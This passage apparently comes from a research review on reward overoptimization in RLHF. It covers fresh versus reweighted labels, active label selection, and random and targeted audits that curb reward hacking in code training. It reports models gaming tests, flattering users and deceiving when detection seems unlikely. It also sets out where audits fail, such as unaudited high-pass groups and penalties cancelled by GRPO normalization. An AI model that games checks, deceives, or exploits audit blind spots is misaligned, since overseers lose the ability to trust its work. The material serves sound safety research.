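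These results help separate the benefit of newer labels from that of having more of them. The newest-only reward model in round four had no more labels than the one in round one, so its better results must come mainly from labelling a more advanced policy. Pooling had four times as many labels by then. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the newest labels alone, which suggests that pooling does better mostly because it has more labels. However, the newest-only setting is the one with four seeds, so small differences from it are uncertain.

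Asghari and colleagues, whose exploration method needed a tenth of the usual labels, compared training on fresh labels with training on the same number of old ones. One version collected every label on the original policy's outputs. Another paused after every 25,600 comparisons, retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the labels so far, and collected the next batch on the new policy's outputs. The second version did much better. Shorter intervals help more but require more retraining, so their preferred method instead makes small updates to the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.

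In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the proxy and true rewards narrowed from round to round, but the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and true scores, because an average can hide errors on the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again once the policy moved well beyond the responses in the reward model's data. Retraining increases how far the policy can move before the reward model becomes unreliable, but doesn't remove the limit.

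They also tried to keep information from earlier rounds by combining the reward models from all rounds, averaging their scores, averaging their weights, or taking the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these clearly beat using the latest one alone. The example about answer length suggests one reason. The first reward model's score rises by 6 points per hundred words and the second's falls by 6, so their average doesn't depend on length. A single model that could learn a curve from both sets of labels would find the ideal of 500 words.

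With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked almost as well as pooling by the fourth round. Both approaches add computation, since pooling makes each reward model slower to train than the last, while an ensemble of past reward models has to score every response during policy training.

Wolf and colleagues also ask whether the loop will settle. They borrow a definition from research on *performative prediction*, which studies models that influence the data they are later trained on. A reward model is *performatively stable* if training a policy against it, and then retraining it on that policy's responses, leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Policies trained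 with PPO generally don't meet this condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Stability would not guarantee good behaviour either. If the policy always flattered, the loop could settle into a misaligned steady state even with correct labels.

### Fifteen versions of a chatbot at Meta

Meta has used a similar loop with human annotators and real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in conversations on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, Meta gathered recent conversations, had trained annotators rank alternative responses by how engaging they were, and then updated the reward models and the policy. Some of the alternatives came from a pool of different models or from prompts that asked for a rewrite, so the annotators were not just comparing the current policy's responses with each other.

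After the public launch, Meta tested eight versions of the chatbot on randomly chosen users for seven days each. Seven of them increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the chatbot) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used it when they did).

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from real users, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. Breadth of engagement hardly changed, and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted the reward model, and decided to keep the win rate on the reward model's scores below 65% in future. The next three versions raised engagement again.

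One failure is weak evidence for a threshold of exactly 65%, but it suggests that trainers who collect fresh labels still need to limit how far the policy moves between rounds. The loop kept raising engagement, which is what the annotators judged, but engagement doesn't measure honesty, and a more engaging chatbot could also be more flattering.

### Reweighting the labels already collected

Ackermann and colleagues agree that the reward model should fit the current policy, but they argue that trainers can achieve this without any new labels. They use *importance weighting*, which makes an old comparison count for more if the new policy is more likely to write the two responses in it. For responses a and b, the weight is

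(π_new(a) / π_old(a)) × (π_new(b) / π_old(b)).

Suppose the old policy used a bulleted list in 10% of its answers and the new one does so in 60%, with nothing else changed. A comparison between two lists then gets a weight of 36, one between a list and a plain answer about 2.7, and one between two plain answers about 0.2. On average, the weighted comparisons resemble those the new policy would have produced.

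Weighting adds noise, because only about ten of 1,000 old comparisons involve two lists, and those ten now carry 36% of the total weight. By a standard formula, the weighted data are only about as informative as 70 equally weighted comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reward model's error shrinks as labels accumulate, but their bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight. The problem is much worse with real responses, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of words.

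The theory also requires that the old policy could have produced any response the new one produces. Language models technically satisfy this because they give every response some probability, but a response that was never sampled has no label to reweight.

Weighting makes the reward model more accurate about what the policy does now, but it can also leave the model with less evidence about what the policy should do instead. If the old policy flattered half the time and the new one flatters 99% of the time, a comparison between flattery and honesty counts only about 1/25 as much as before.

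To control the noise, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that is a million times more likely under the new policy then counts only about 1.4% more than a pair whose probability hasn't changed. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrained the reward model and moved the KL anchor to the latest policy.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. The table gives each policy's percentage win rate against reference answers.

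| Policy and task | Ordinary training | Reweighting, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The gains were large for summaries and modest for the chatbot. Only the first row is an average over several seeds. The method also worked when GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and the verdicts, raising the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%.

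But most of the improvement may not come from reweighting. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the KL anchor while keeping the original reward model won 67.5%, so that change alone produced about two thirds of the gain. This isn't surprising, since the flattened weights differ so little from one another. Ackermann and colleagues don't compare their method with a policy trained on fresh labels, so their results show that trainers can get more out of old labels, but not that old labels are as good as new ones.

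### Getting more from each label

If trainers do need fresh labels, they can try to learn more from each one. A choice between two responses provides at most one bit of information, but a written review can provide much more. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train the policy against a proxy, which is a language model about as capable as the policy. They repeatedly stop to collect an expert's written feedback on the policy's latest outputs, then update the proxy and continue training.

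Ye and Benton used stronger models in place of human experts. In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 reviewed them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for alignment research and Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the plans. Training directly on the reviewer's scores, with up to roughly 100,000 reviews, raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of that gain they could get with fewer reviews.

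The method that used the fewest reviews turned them into a grading guide and put it in the proxy's prompt. This achieved about 35% of the possible gain with 50 times fewer reviews for stories and 30 times fewer for plans. But for plans, the proxy had already achieved 39% without a guide. Fine-tuning the proxy on the reviews worked better. For stories, it achieved about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer reviews, and the full gain with three times fewer. For plans, it achieved the full gain with ten times fewer.

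When Ye and Benton trained a proxy on the expert's scores but not the written comments, using as much data as in their largest fine-tuning run, the policy overoptimized within 200 steps of every update. A proxy trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both. Comments could also help with a policy that always flatters, because a reviewer can write that an answer should have corrected the user even when there is no honest answer to compare it with.

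These savings are in the number of reviews. A detailed review of a research plan takes a person much longer than picking the better of two answers, so how much labour is saved depends on what the reviews replace. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

Another way to save labels is to choose carefully which outputs people see. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment is positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would waste a label, while comparing "positive" with "Neutral" would be informative. Their method picks the pair on which its estimates of the labeller's choice vary most.

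Singhal and colleagues select prompts as well as pairs. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and every reward model in an ensemble votes for the best one. The prompt goes to the labeller if the votes are scattered, but if they mostly agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself. The ensemble's labels train only the policy, because reward models trained on their own labels would gradually become corrupted.

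With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method took 18,300 labels. The closest earlier method used 27,300 to reach almost exactly the same score on a standard test, and online training with randomly drawn pairs used 38,400 and scored lower. To test whether the choice of prompts mattered, Singhal and colleagues also trained a smaller model with the same proportion of prompts sent to the labeller, but picked at random. This model did worse on average than one trained on selected prompts at every label count they compared. The labeller was a reward model, which, unlike a person, always gave the same verdict on the same pair.

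*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) draws candidate responses from 30 language models, then chooses two for a model judge to compare. Its best methods matched or beat results from standard datasets with as little as one sixth of the labelled data. Using many models also helps to supply responses that the current policy would never write, but each label requires generating 30 answers.

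Researchers disagree about which pairs are worth labelling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours nearly tied pairs, because their outcome is hardest to predict, and derives a guarantee on the number of labels required. Melikidze and colleagues get better results from pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Singhal and colleagues discard pairs for which their reward models predict nearly even odds, which helps slightly. Part of the disagreement may come from different aims, since a near-tie can refine a reward model, while a clear contrast gives the policy a better example to learn from. Trainers can also choose whom to ask, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the choice of annotators and comparisons as a single problem of experimental design.

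Careful selection doesn't always beat random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares random selection with a method that picks prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then picks pairs with a large difference in implied reward. Oh and colleagues tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The method gave no consistent advantage, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It helped one fragile model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed under random selection. This was the only selection method they tested, and it doesn't use disagreement among reward models, so their result doesn't contradict Singhal and colleagues'. However, Ye and Benton found no improvement over random choice when they chose outputs on which the proxy's grades varied most or differed most from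 the expert's.

| Method | Labels needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing pairs by uncertainty, with continual updates | Under 20,000 instead of 200,000 | Same performance |
| Sending only disputed prompts to the labeller | 18,300 instead of 27,300 | Same performance |
| Choosing pairs with a large predicted difference | As little as one sixth | Same or better |
| Fine-tuning a proxy on written reviews, stories | One third | Full gain |
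| The same, stories | As little as one twentieth | About 80% of the gain |
| The same, research plans | One tenth | Full gain |
| Choosing varied prompts and clear contrasts | No consistent saving | Same performance |

Each method has a different baseline, so the savings can't be used to rank the methods. The tenfold saving in the first row is relative to training that never collects labels on the new policy, while the saving in the second row is relative to a method that already collects them.

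All of these experiments used models as labellers and most measured average performance, so they are not a good test of whether a selection rule finds the errors that matter most. If all the reward models in an ensemble share an error, a rule that sends people only the prompts on which the models disagree will miss it. Trainers could guard against this by also sending people some prompts at random. If a shared error affects 1% of prompts, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected prompt.

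## Auditing a random share of the learner's work

Trainers can use random checks to change rewards as well as to find unknown errors. In an *audit*, they apply a more reliable check that takes more resources to a random sample of the learner's outputs, and change the reward of any output that fails. A company training a model to write code might run a few quick tests on every program and a much longer set of tests on one program in three.

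Suppose the quick tests cost a cent per program and the long ones a dollar. Running both on every program costs $1.01 per program, while running the long tests on only a random third costs about 34 cents on average. The model finishes each program before anyone chooses which ones to audit, so it can't limit its honest work to the audited programs. If the penalty is large enough, cheating lowers the model's average reward even though most of the cheating goes undetected.

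An audit also provides information that the existing rewards don't contain. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training in which an automatic check, such as a set of tests, supplies the reward. It calls an output a *hack* if it passes the check without doing the task. The check gives the same rewards whether all the outputs it accepts are correct or some are hacks, so training runs the same way and leaves the same record in both cases. Someone who has only that record can't tell the two cases apart, and has no guaranteed way to reduce hacks without also losing correct answers. Afrin and Shihab's result about errors shared by a whole ensemble has the same basis. Outside knowledge of the task can distinguish the two cases, and audits are one way to get it.

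Moya and colleagues also give a reason to audit early. As hacks make up more of the accepted outputs, they account for more of the reward, so training can reinforce them more strongly. In one simulation, the check accepted two thirds of outputs at the start. Training improved both the reward and the true rate of correct answers when 10% of the accepted outputs were hacks, but when half were hacks, the reward rose while correctness fell from the beginning.

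### When hacking stops paying

Say that a hack earns a if nobody audits it and c if an audit catches it, and that an honest failure earns b. At an audit rate of q, a hack earns (1 − q)a + qc on average. This is less than b when

q > (a − b) / (a − c).

The formula assumes that audits detect every hack in the work they cover. If they detect only 80% of those hacks, trainers have to divide the required rate by 0.8.

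Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a model on programming problems from the website LeetCode. A program that passed the cheap check earned 3.5, a program that failed it earned 0.5, and in the main experiments a caught hack earned −2.5. By the formula, hacking stops paying at an audit rate of 3/6, or 50%. The budget covered only 33% of the programs that passed. At that rate a hack still earns about 1.5 on average, three times as much as a failure. (This is our own calculation, not one from the paper.)

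The formula compares hacking with failing, which makes sense if the model tries to solve the problem and includes a hack as a backup, because the hack then matters only when the solution is wrong. If the model hacks instead of making an honest attempt that would succeed 40% of the time, it also gives up that chance of success, and the threshold falls to 30%. In the LeetCode runs with random audits, the models seem to have used hacks as backups, since by the end of every such run at least 95% of the correct programs also contained an attempt to game the check.

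The formula also suggests that trainers can save on audits by raising the penalty:

| Reward for a caught hack | Audit rate above which hacking stops paying |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | None: even at 100% it only breaks even |
| −2.5 | 50% |
| −11.5 | 20% |
| −26.5 | 10% |

Unfortunately, this trade-off can break down in a common training algorithm, because the algorithm rescales the rewards before using them.

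### Audits in the two-action model

In case B, where users approve of 70% of flattering answers and 40% of honest ones, audits can help by changing the approval rates.

Suppose that an auditor replaces the user's verdict on a random share q of answers, always approving honesty and never approving flattery. (Whether real auditors could do this reliably is another matter.) Approval of flattery falls to 0.7(1 − q), and approval of honesty rises to 0.4 + 0.6q. The restricted learner then settles as follows:

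| Share of answers audited | Where the restricted learner settles |
|---|---|
| Below 17% | Flattery |
| 17% to 29% | Flattery or honesty, depending on where it starts |
| Above 29% | Honesty |

We also calculated these thresholds ourselves. Above the upper one, approval of flattery drops below one half, so even a learner that never tries honesty will eventually stop flattering. In case A, where users approve of 60% of flattering answers, the corresponding threshold is only 17%.

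A short period of intensive auditing can require fewer audits in total than a long period at a rate just above the threshold. Suppose the learner in case B remembers 1,000 flattering answers, 700 of which won approval. If 30% of new answers are audited, it takes about 20,000 more flattering answers and 6,000 audits to reverse its belief. If half are audited, it takes about 1,330 answers and 670 audits. If all are audited, it takes 400 answers and 400 audits.

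Once the learner is honest, the trainers can cut the audit rate to just above 17% and the learner will stay honest. Below 17%, users' own verdicts dominate again and the learner returns to flattery.

### Random and targeted audits of code

Li and colleagues ran the most informative test of audits during training. They used two environments in which earlier researchers had seen models learn to hack. In LeetCode, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs, and a hack was a program that passed the less reliable check but failed the problem's real tests. In Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers into a target number, and the reliable check tested whether it had done so.

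Both models started from a point in unaudited training where about a quarter of their outputs were hacks. The researchers then trained them for 40 more steps under different audit rules. They registered each comparison's arms, main measure and decision rule before starting the runs. The audit budget was a fixed fraction of the outputs that passed the initial check, 33% for LeetCode and 28% for Countdown-Code.

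Training used GRPO, which compares each output with a group of others for the same prompt. The researchers compared three ways to use the audit budget: auditing individual outputs at random, whole groups in random order, or whole groups starting with those that had the fewest passes. The table shows the percentage of hacks in the last ten steps on LeetCode. Each range covers three runs, as does the last row, where all three ended at 0.0%. The other figures come from single runs.

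| What the auditors checked | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 53.4 |
| Individual passes at random, 33% | −2.5 | 45.6 to 55.8 |
| Whole groups at random, 33% | −2.5 | 36.3 to 51.7 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first, 33% | −2.5 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Eight random groups per step | 0.5 | 42.5 |
| Eight groups with the fewest passes per step | 0.5 | 46.4 |
| Eight groups with the fewest passes per step | −2.5 | 0.04 |
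| Every pass | 0.5 | 1.4 to 21.1 |
| Every pass | −2.5 | 0.0 |

Random audits with the −2.5 penalty did little, as we would expect from the formula at a rate well below 50%. Targeting the groups with few passes removed almost all hacking within about ten steps. It also used about half as many audits as either random rule, because the budget shrinks as fewer hacks pass.

In the rows with a reward of 0.5, a caught hack counts the same as any other failure, so the model loses nothing by including a hack as a backup. One run still had 21% hacks even with every pass audited on these terms. Programs that solved the problem and also tried to game the check earned full reward, so training kept reinforcing the attempt.

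The difference carried over to LeetCode problems outside the training set, where the models trained with random group audits hacked in 49 to 62% of their outputs, compared with 0.1 to 0.3% for those trained with targeted audits. Their rates of correct answers didn't detectably differ. In Countdown-Code, hacks made up 50.1% of late outputs in the one run with random group audits and 0.1% under targeted audits. The targeted run also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new problems.

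### Why the groups with few passes matter most

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and, in the usual version, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the output's *advantage*, which sets how strongly training pushes towards or away from that output.

A hack therefore gains most when few other outputs pass. In a LeetCode group of 16 where every output earns either 3.5 or 0.5, the advantage of a passing output is:

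| Passing outputs in the group | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 15 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0 |

Catching a hack that is its group's only pass removes almost four times as much encouragement as catching one among eight passes. In practice, a pass was also more likely to be a hack if few others in its group passed. During the first five steps on LeetCode, 55 to 63% of targeted audits caught a hack, compared with 44 to 46% when groups were audited in random order.

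Li and colleagues prove that auditing the groups with the fewest passes first minimizes the total advantage left on hacks, if the value of an audit doesn't increase with the number of passes. The reasoning is the same as for packing a bag with a weight limit, where it is best to start with the items worth the most per kilogram. The proof covers rules that audit whole groups, choose them only by the number of passes and give every caught hack the same reward. Rules that look at the outputs themselves could do better.

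They also predicted that an audit rule would suppress hacking if the total advantage on hacks was negative at the starting point, and that hacking would persist if it was positive. These predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had registered the prediction beforehand. The size of the total was less useful than its sign. A more elaborate rule made the total more negative than targeted group audits did, but it performed worse in training.

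### Why a heavier penalty stops helping

The −2.5 reward is what Li and colleagues call the *reflected penalty*, c = 2b − a. It is as far below the reward for failure, b, as the reward for a pass, a, is above it. In a group with four hacks and twelve failures, each hack has an advantage of 1.68 and each failure −0.56 if there is no audit. If auditors catch all four hacks and give them the failure reward of 0.5, every output has the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If they give the hacks −2.5 instead, the advantages change sign, to −1.68 for each hack and 0.56 for each failure.

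If they give the four hacks −11.5 instead, the advantages are still −1.68 and 0.56. The standard deviation of the group's rewards grows in proportion to the penalty, so dividing by it cancels the increase. When auditors catch every hack in such a group, giving the hacks any reward below 0.5 has essentially the same effect.

If they catch only one of the four, a heavier penalty makes some difference, but with a limit. We calculated the following advantages from the GRPO formula:

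| Reward for the one caught hack | Caught hack | Each of the three other hacks | Each of the twelve failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | −2.25 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| −11.5 | −3.50 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| −100 | −3.75 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The caught hack's advantage can't fall below −3.75 in a group of 16, however large the penalty. The other hacks in the group keep a positive advantage because the one very low reward pulls the group's average below their rewards. The penalty has no effect in groups that nobody audits.

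So trainers who use this version of GRPO can't rely on the simple formula when using larger penalties to make up for fewer audits. At a penalty of −11.5, the formula predicts that a 20% audit rate is enough. But when Li and colleagues tried that penalty with random audits at a 40% rate, auditing whole groups failed to suppress hacking in both runs. Auditing individual outputs suppressed it in one run but left a hack rate of about 14% in the other.

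Without the division by the standard deviation, the expected update depends only on each output's chance of an audit multiplied by the change in its reward. The formula then gives the right direction on average for a group of hacks and failures. Some recent versions of GRPO leave out the division. In Countdown-Code, targeted audits worked without the division and produced more correct answers during training, though the answers were longer.

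### How small the budget can be

Targeting audits reduces the number needed, but there is still a minimum. On LeetCode, auditing 20% of passes suppressed hacking in both runs, while auditing 10% left the hack rate above 40% in both. In a single run at 10% with the heavier −11.5 penalty, hacking fell to about 2% and then began to rise. When the researchers continued the run, it reached 45% within ten more steps.

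Auditing 10% did work in one run, which multiplied the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1 after the division. This left 0.04% hacks with a third as many audits as the 33% budget. The result suggests a small number of audits can be enough if their effect on training isn't capped.

Targeting also has a weakness that random audits don't. Groups with many passes go unaudited, and it is fairly predictable which groups those will be. When Li and colleagues gave caught hacks 0.5, hacking spread into those groups. The share of hacks in groups where at least 12 of the 16 outputs passed rose from about half to more than 80%. By then, the groups with the fewest passes contained no more hacks than randomly chosen groups. With the stronger penalty, hacking collapsed before it could spread, but that might not happen if the model already hacks on most problems.

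The experiments reversed a growing hacking habit in small models over 40 steps, but the researchers haven't tested whether it comes back over longer training. They also had the resources to run their reliable check on everything, but chose to limit its use for the experiment.

### Making a sample stand in for a full audit

Trainers can try to match the effect of a full audit by auditing a random share of the outputs and giving more weight to each hack they find. If they audit a quarter of the outputs, they count each hack they find four times, so the average correction is the same as if they had audited everything. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. It requires every accepted output to have some chance of an audit, since no weight can make up for outputs that auditors never look at.

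Moya and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The task was to replace a series of digits according to a rule, and the automatic check covered only part of the answer. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of answers that passed the check from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. When the researchers audited a random 25% of the answers that passed and added a weighted correction, the model got 95.2% correct. This took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for a full audit, which reached 97.2%.

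Random audits of a quarter of the outputs succeeded here, although random audits of a third failed on LeetCode. One likely reason is that Moya and colleagues applied a separate correction instead of putting the penalty into the reward. They estimated which change to the model would make hacks less likely, and made that change at least as large as the ordinary training step. A low audit rate made the direction of the correction less certain but didn't make the correction weaker. The task was also far simpler than LeetCode, and other methods of correction might have worked just as well on it.

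They also removed the part of the correction that would have changed how often the check accepted the model's answers, so that correct answers would replace hacks without making the model fail more. In the experiment, this sped up learning but made no clear difference to the final result.

The method didn't transfer well to Countdown-Code. Li and colleagues found that the original version ruined their model within one step, so they adapted it, and hacking then rose to 64.8%. Leaving out the component that protects the acceptance rate brought this down to 15.2%. These results are a reason for caution about generalizing from the digit task, though they aren't a clean test of the original method, because its guarantees don't cover the adapted version.

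A simpler form of weighting did suppress hacking in Countdown-Code. It penalizes caught hacks enough that the average reward for a hack equals the −0.8 it would get under a full audit. At an audit rate of 28%, this means a caught hack gets −5.94. Without the division by the standard deviation, this weighting brought late hacking below 1% in all three runs. With the division, late hacking was still 19% in the only run, because the cap on advantages cancelled most of the extra weight.

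They also tested a method proposed by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman. Those researchers had used fixed records of coding agents to study how accurately partial audits estimate a full one, and had not trained a model. Their method avoids the cap by applying the weight after the division, to the advantages of a whole audited group. It reduced late hacking to about 2% or less.

Both forms of weighting reduced accuracy. The table compares the share of new Countdown-Code problems each model solved with the share solved after targeted audits at the same budget.

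| Audit method | Passes audited | Difference in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Full audit | All | −2.2 to +2.1 |
| Individual outputs at random, weighted | 28% | −11.8 to −6.1 |
| Whole groups at random, weighted | 28% | −11.5 to −8.0 |
| Whole groups, weighted, favouring few passes (one run) | 28% | −1.2 |

The two random methods aim at the same average update as a full audit, and the full audit did about as well as targeted audits, so the random methods' worse results must come from the randomness. At an audit rate of 28%, a weighted correction is either zero or about 3.6 times its proper size, and its standard deviation is about 1.6 times the correct value. Training adds up many such updates, but the errors apparently don't cancel out. Li and colleagues couldn't identify which part of the noise did the damage. Some models also wrote answers that exceeded the length limit,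 but this explained little of the gap.

Targeted audits make the opposite compromise. Their updates are less noisy, but the average update differs from that of a full audit. The last row of the table combines the two approaches by giving groups with few passes a higher chance of an audit and weighting the results accordingly. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the researchers used 5,250 extra checks to choose those chances and didn't count them in the budget. The full audit used fewer checks in its whole run, so the combined method would only save money if the same settings worked for many runs.

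### Learned auditors

In the experiments with code and digits, a program that has the correct answer can do the auditing. No such program exists for most of what a chatbot writes. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a second network to audit in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*.

Their method first trains a "hacker" and an auditor against each other. The hacker is a language model that learns to write responses that score highly with a frozen reward model while avoiding detection. The auditor learns to tell those responses from ones that people preferred, using the reward model's internal activations. Once the auditor is good at this, the researchers freeze it and train the real policy. They multiply each response's reward by the auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, raised to an adjustable power. With a power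 of 1, a response that scores 4 and that the auditor gives a 10% chance of being genuine gets a reward of 0.4.

Before reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was sycophantic 34.1% of the time on a test of whether it sticks to a correct answer when the user disagrees. Ordinary training raised this to 67.6%. The rate was 53.8% with a KL penalty, 49.8% with an ensemble of reward models and 36.4% with the auditor. The auditor preserved nearly all of the gain in helpfulness, whereas the KL penalty reduced that gain by about nine points. In a coding task, the auditor cut the rate of gaming the tests from 56.9% to 18.4%.

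These are large improvements, but the auditor examines every response rather than a random share. The auditor also depends on the reward model, because it can use only the information in the reward model's activations. The examples of genuine responses come from human preferences, which may favour flattery. Beigi and colleagues reduce that risk by checking the examples against a separate measure of quality for each task. Where such a measure exists, trainers could also use it directly for audits.

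### Audits in large-scale training

Companies have begun to audit the training of large models for hacks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi, describes the training of two models, the larger with about a trillion parameters. Before training, Xiaomi had an agent search the coding environments for ways to cheat, fixed what it found, and repeated this until the agent could find no more. During training, Xiaomi regularly audited records of the models' work for new problems.

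A separate grader model corrected rewards during training. For most coding tasks, when some attempts at a problem passed and others failed, the grader examined them all together. It could read the code and run its own tests. If it confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked or external solution, it set the reward to zero before advantages were calculated. It also ranked honest solutions by quality. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both trained models. All grading combined used 12.7% of the larger model's reinforcement learning compute.

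This shows that checking work on a large scale is practical, at least where tests can supply much of the evidence. The 2% figure is harder to interpret, because it leaves out any hacks that the grader missed. Xiaomi also doesn't compare it with a run without the correction, so the clean-up before training may explain much of the result. Xiaomi treats a confirmed hack as a failure, the same lenient rule that left up to 21% hacks on LeetCode when auditors checked every pass, though the Xiaomi models probably began with far fewer hacks.

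The word "audit" therefore covers quite different arrangements:

| Method | Source of the verdict | Choice of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Moya and colleagues | The correct answer | Random |
| Li and colleagues, random rules | Fuller tests or a check of the answer | Random |
| Li and colleagues, targeted rule | The same | Fewest passes first, with chance deciding only ties and the last group |
| Beigi and colleagues | A network that reads the reward model's activations | Every response |
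| *MiMo-V2.6*, grader | Xiaomi's own model, which can run tests | Every attempt in the groups it grades |

The first three use evidence from outside the reward being audited. None of the five has an outside organization carry out the audits, as an accounting firm would for a company's books.

Trainers who prefer targeted corrections or a grader that sees everything can still use random selection to measure what those methods miss. If Xiaomi gave 1,000 randomly chosen outputs to a more reliable checker and it found 20 hacks, the true rate would probably be between about 1% and 3%. On LeetCode, a few random audits of groups with many passes would have revealed that hacking was spreading there while the targeted audits covered other groups.

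## Changing what the learner believes or anticipates

An audit deters a learner only if the learner comes to expect it, so a learner that can't believe detection is likely will keep cheating however often auditors catch it. Xu and colleagues, who devised the two-action model, conclude that better data and rewards don't remove the cause of this behaviour, and that designers should restrict what a learner can believe. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that a policy goes wrong because it fails to anticipate its influence on the reward model that will score it next, an influence that standard training ignores.

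### Beliefs about the risk of detection

In Xu and colleagues' model of deception, honesty always earns the same moderate payoff. Deception earns more if it succeeds and much less if someone detects it. In their experiment, honesty earns 10, successful deception 100 and detected deception −100. If the probability of detection is p, deception earns 100 − 200p on average, which is better than honesty as long as p is below 0.45. They call this the *critical risk*. In general,

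critical risk = (payoff for success − payoff for honesty) / (payoff for success − payoff for detection).

This is the same formula as the one for the audit rate above which hacking is no longer worthwhile, except that the learner acts on what it believes the risk of getting caught to be, and its possible beliefs are limited to a fixed range. If it deceives, it sees how often it gets caught and adopts the belief in its range closest to that rate. If it never deceives, it learns nothing about the risk, so any belief in the range remains consistent with the evidence.

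The learner's behaviour then depends on where the range lies:

| Learner | Risks it can believe in | Payoff it expects from deception | True risk above 45% | True risk below 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0 to 10% | 80 to 100 | Deceives | Deceives |
| Conflicted | 10 to 60% | −20 to 80 | Can settle only on honesty, but may try deception again | Deceives or stays honest, depending on its belief |
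| Pessimistic | 90 to 100% | −100 to −80 | Honest | Honest |

Suppose detectors catch the overconfident learner every time. It loses 100 on each attempt, but it can't believe the risk of being caught is above 10%, so it still expects to earn 80 from the next one. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 100% doesn't change that expectation, because the learner believes the risk is 10% at either rate.

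The conflicted learner does respond to detection. If the true risk of being caught is 50%, it learns this by deceiving, and then stops. But while it is honest it gets no further evidence about the risk, so if it later comes to underestimate that risk, nothing contradicts the belief.

A conflicted learner that believes the risk of detection is 50% stays honest, because it expects deception to earn nothing on average. If the true risk is only 20% and the learner tries deception anyway, it discovers the lower risk, expects to earn 60, and keeps deceiving. An exploration bonus would make this discovery more likely. The learner's more accurate belief makes its behaviour worse. Detection still matters for this learner, because trainers could reverse the change in behaviour by raising the detection rate above 45%.

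Xu and colleagues claim that deception depends on the range of beliefs and not on the size of the penalty. Their formula contradicts the claim about penalties, because the critical risk depends on the payoffs. By our calculation, the overconfident learner would stop deceiving if the penalty for being caught exceeded 800 and detectors caught it at least 10% of the time. It would also stop if the payoff for honesty exceeded 80. The pessimistic learner could start deceiving if the payoff for successful deception exceeded 1,000. A minimum on the believed risk therefore prevents deception only when the payoff for deceiving is below a certain size.

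Case B, where exploration can't help because users really do prefer flattery, provides the best argument for restricting beliefs. Suppose designers capped the learner's estimate of approval for flattery, θ, at 0.4. The feedback supports an estimate between 0.6 and 0.7, but the cap holds the learner at 0.4, so it answers honestly without any change to the labels.

The designers would have to know in advance which behaviour they want. Some users of a real chatbot are right, and a blanket restriction would make it contradict them too.

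This remedy deliberately creates a misspecified learner. In case A, where users approve of honesty more often, the opposite remedy would also work. If the learner could represent the two approval rates separately, a little exploration would lead it to honesty. Whether to narrow or widen a learner's beliefs depends on whether knowing the truth about its rewards would lead it to behave well.

### Beliefs set by instruction

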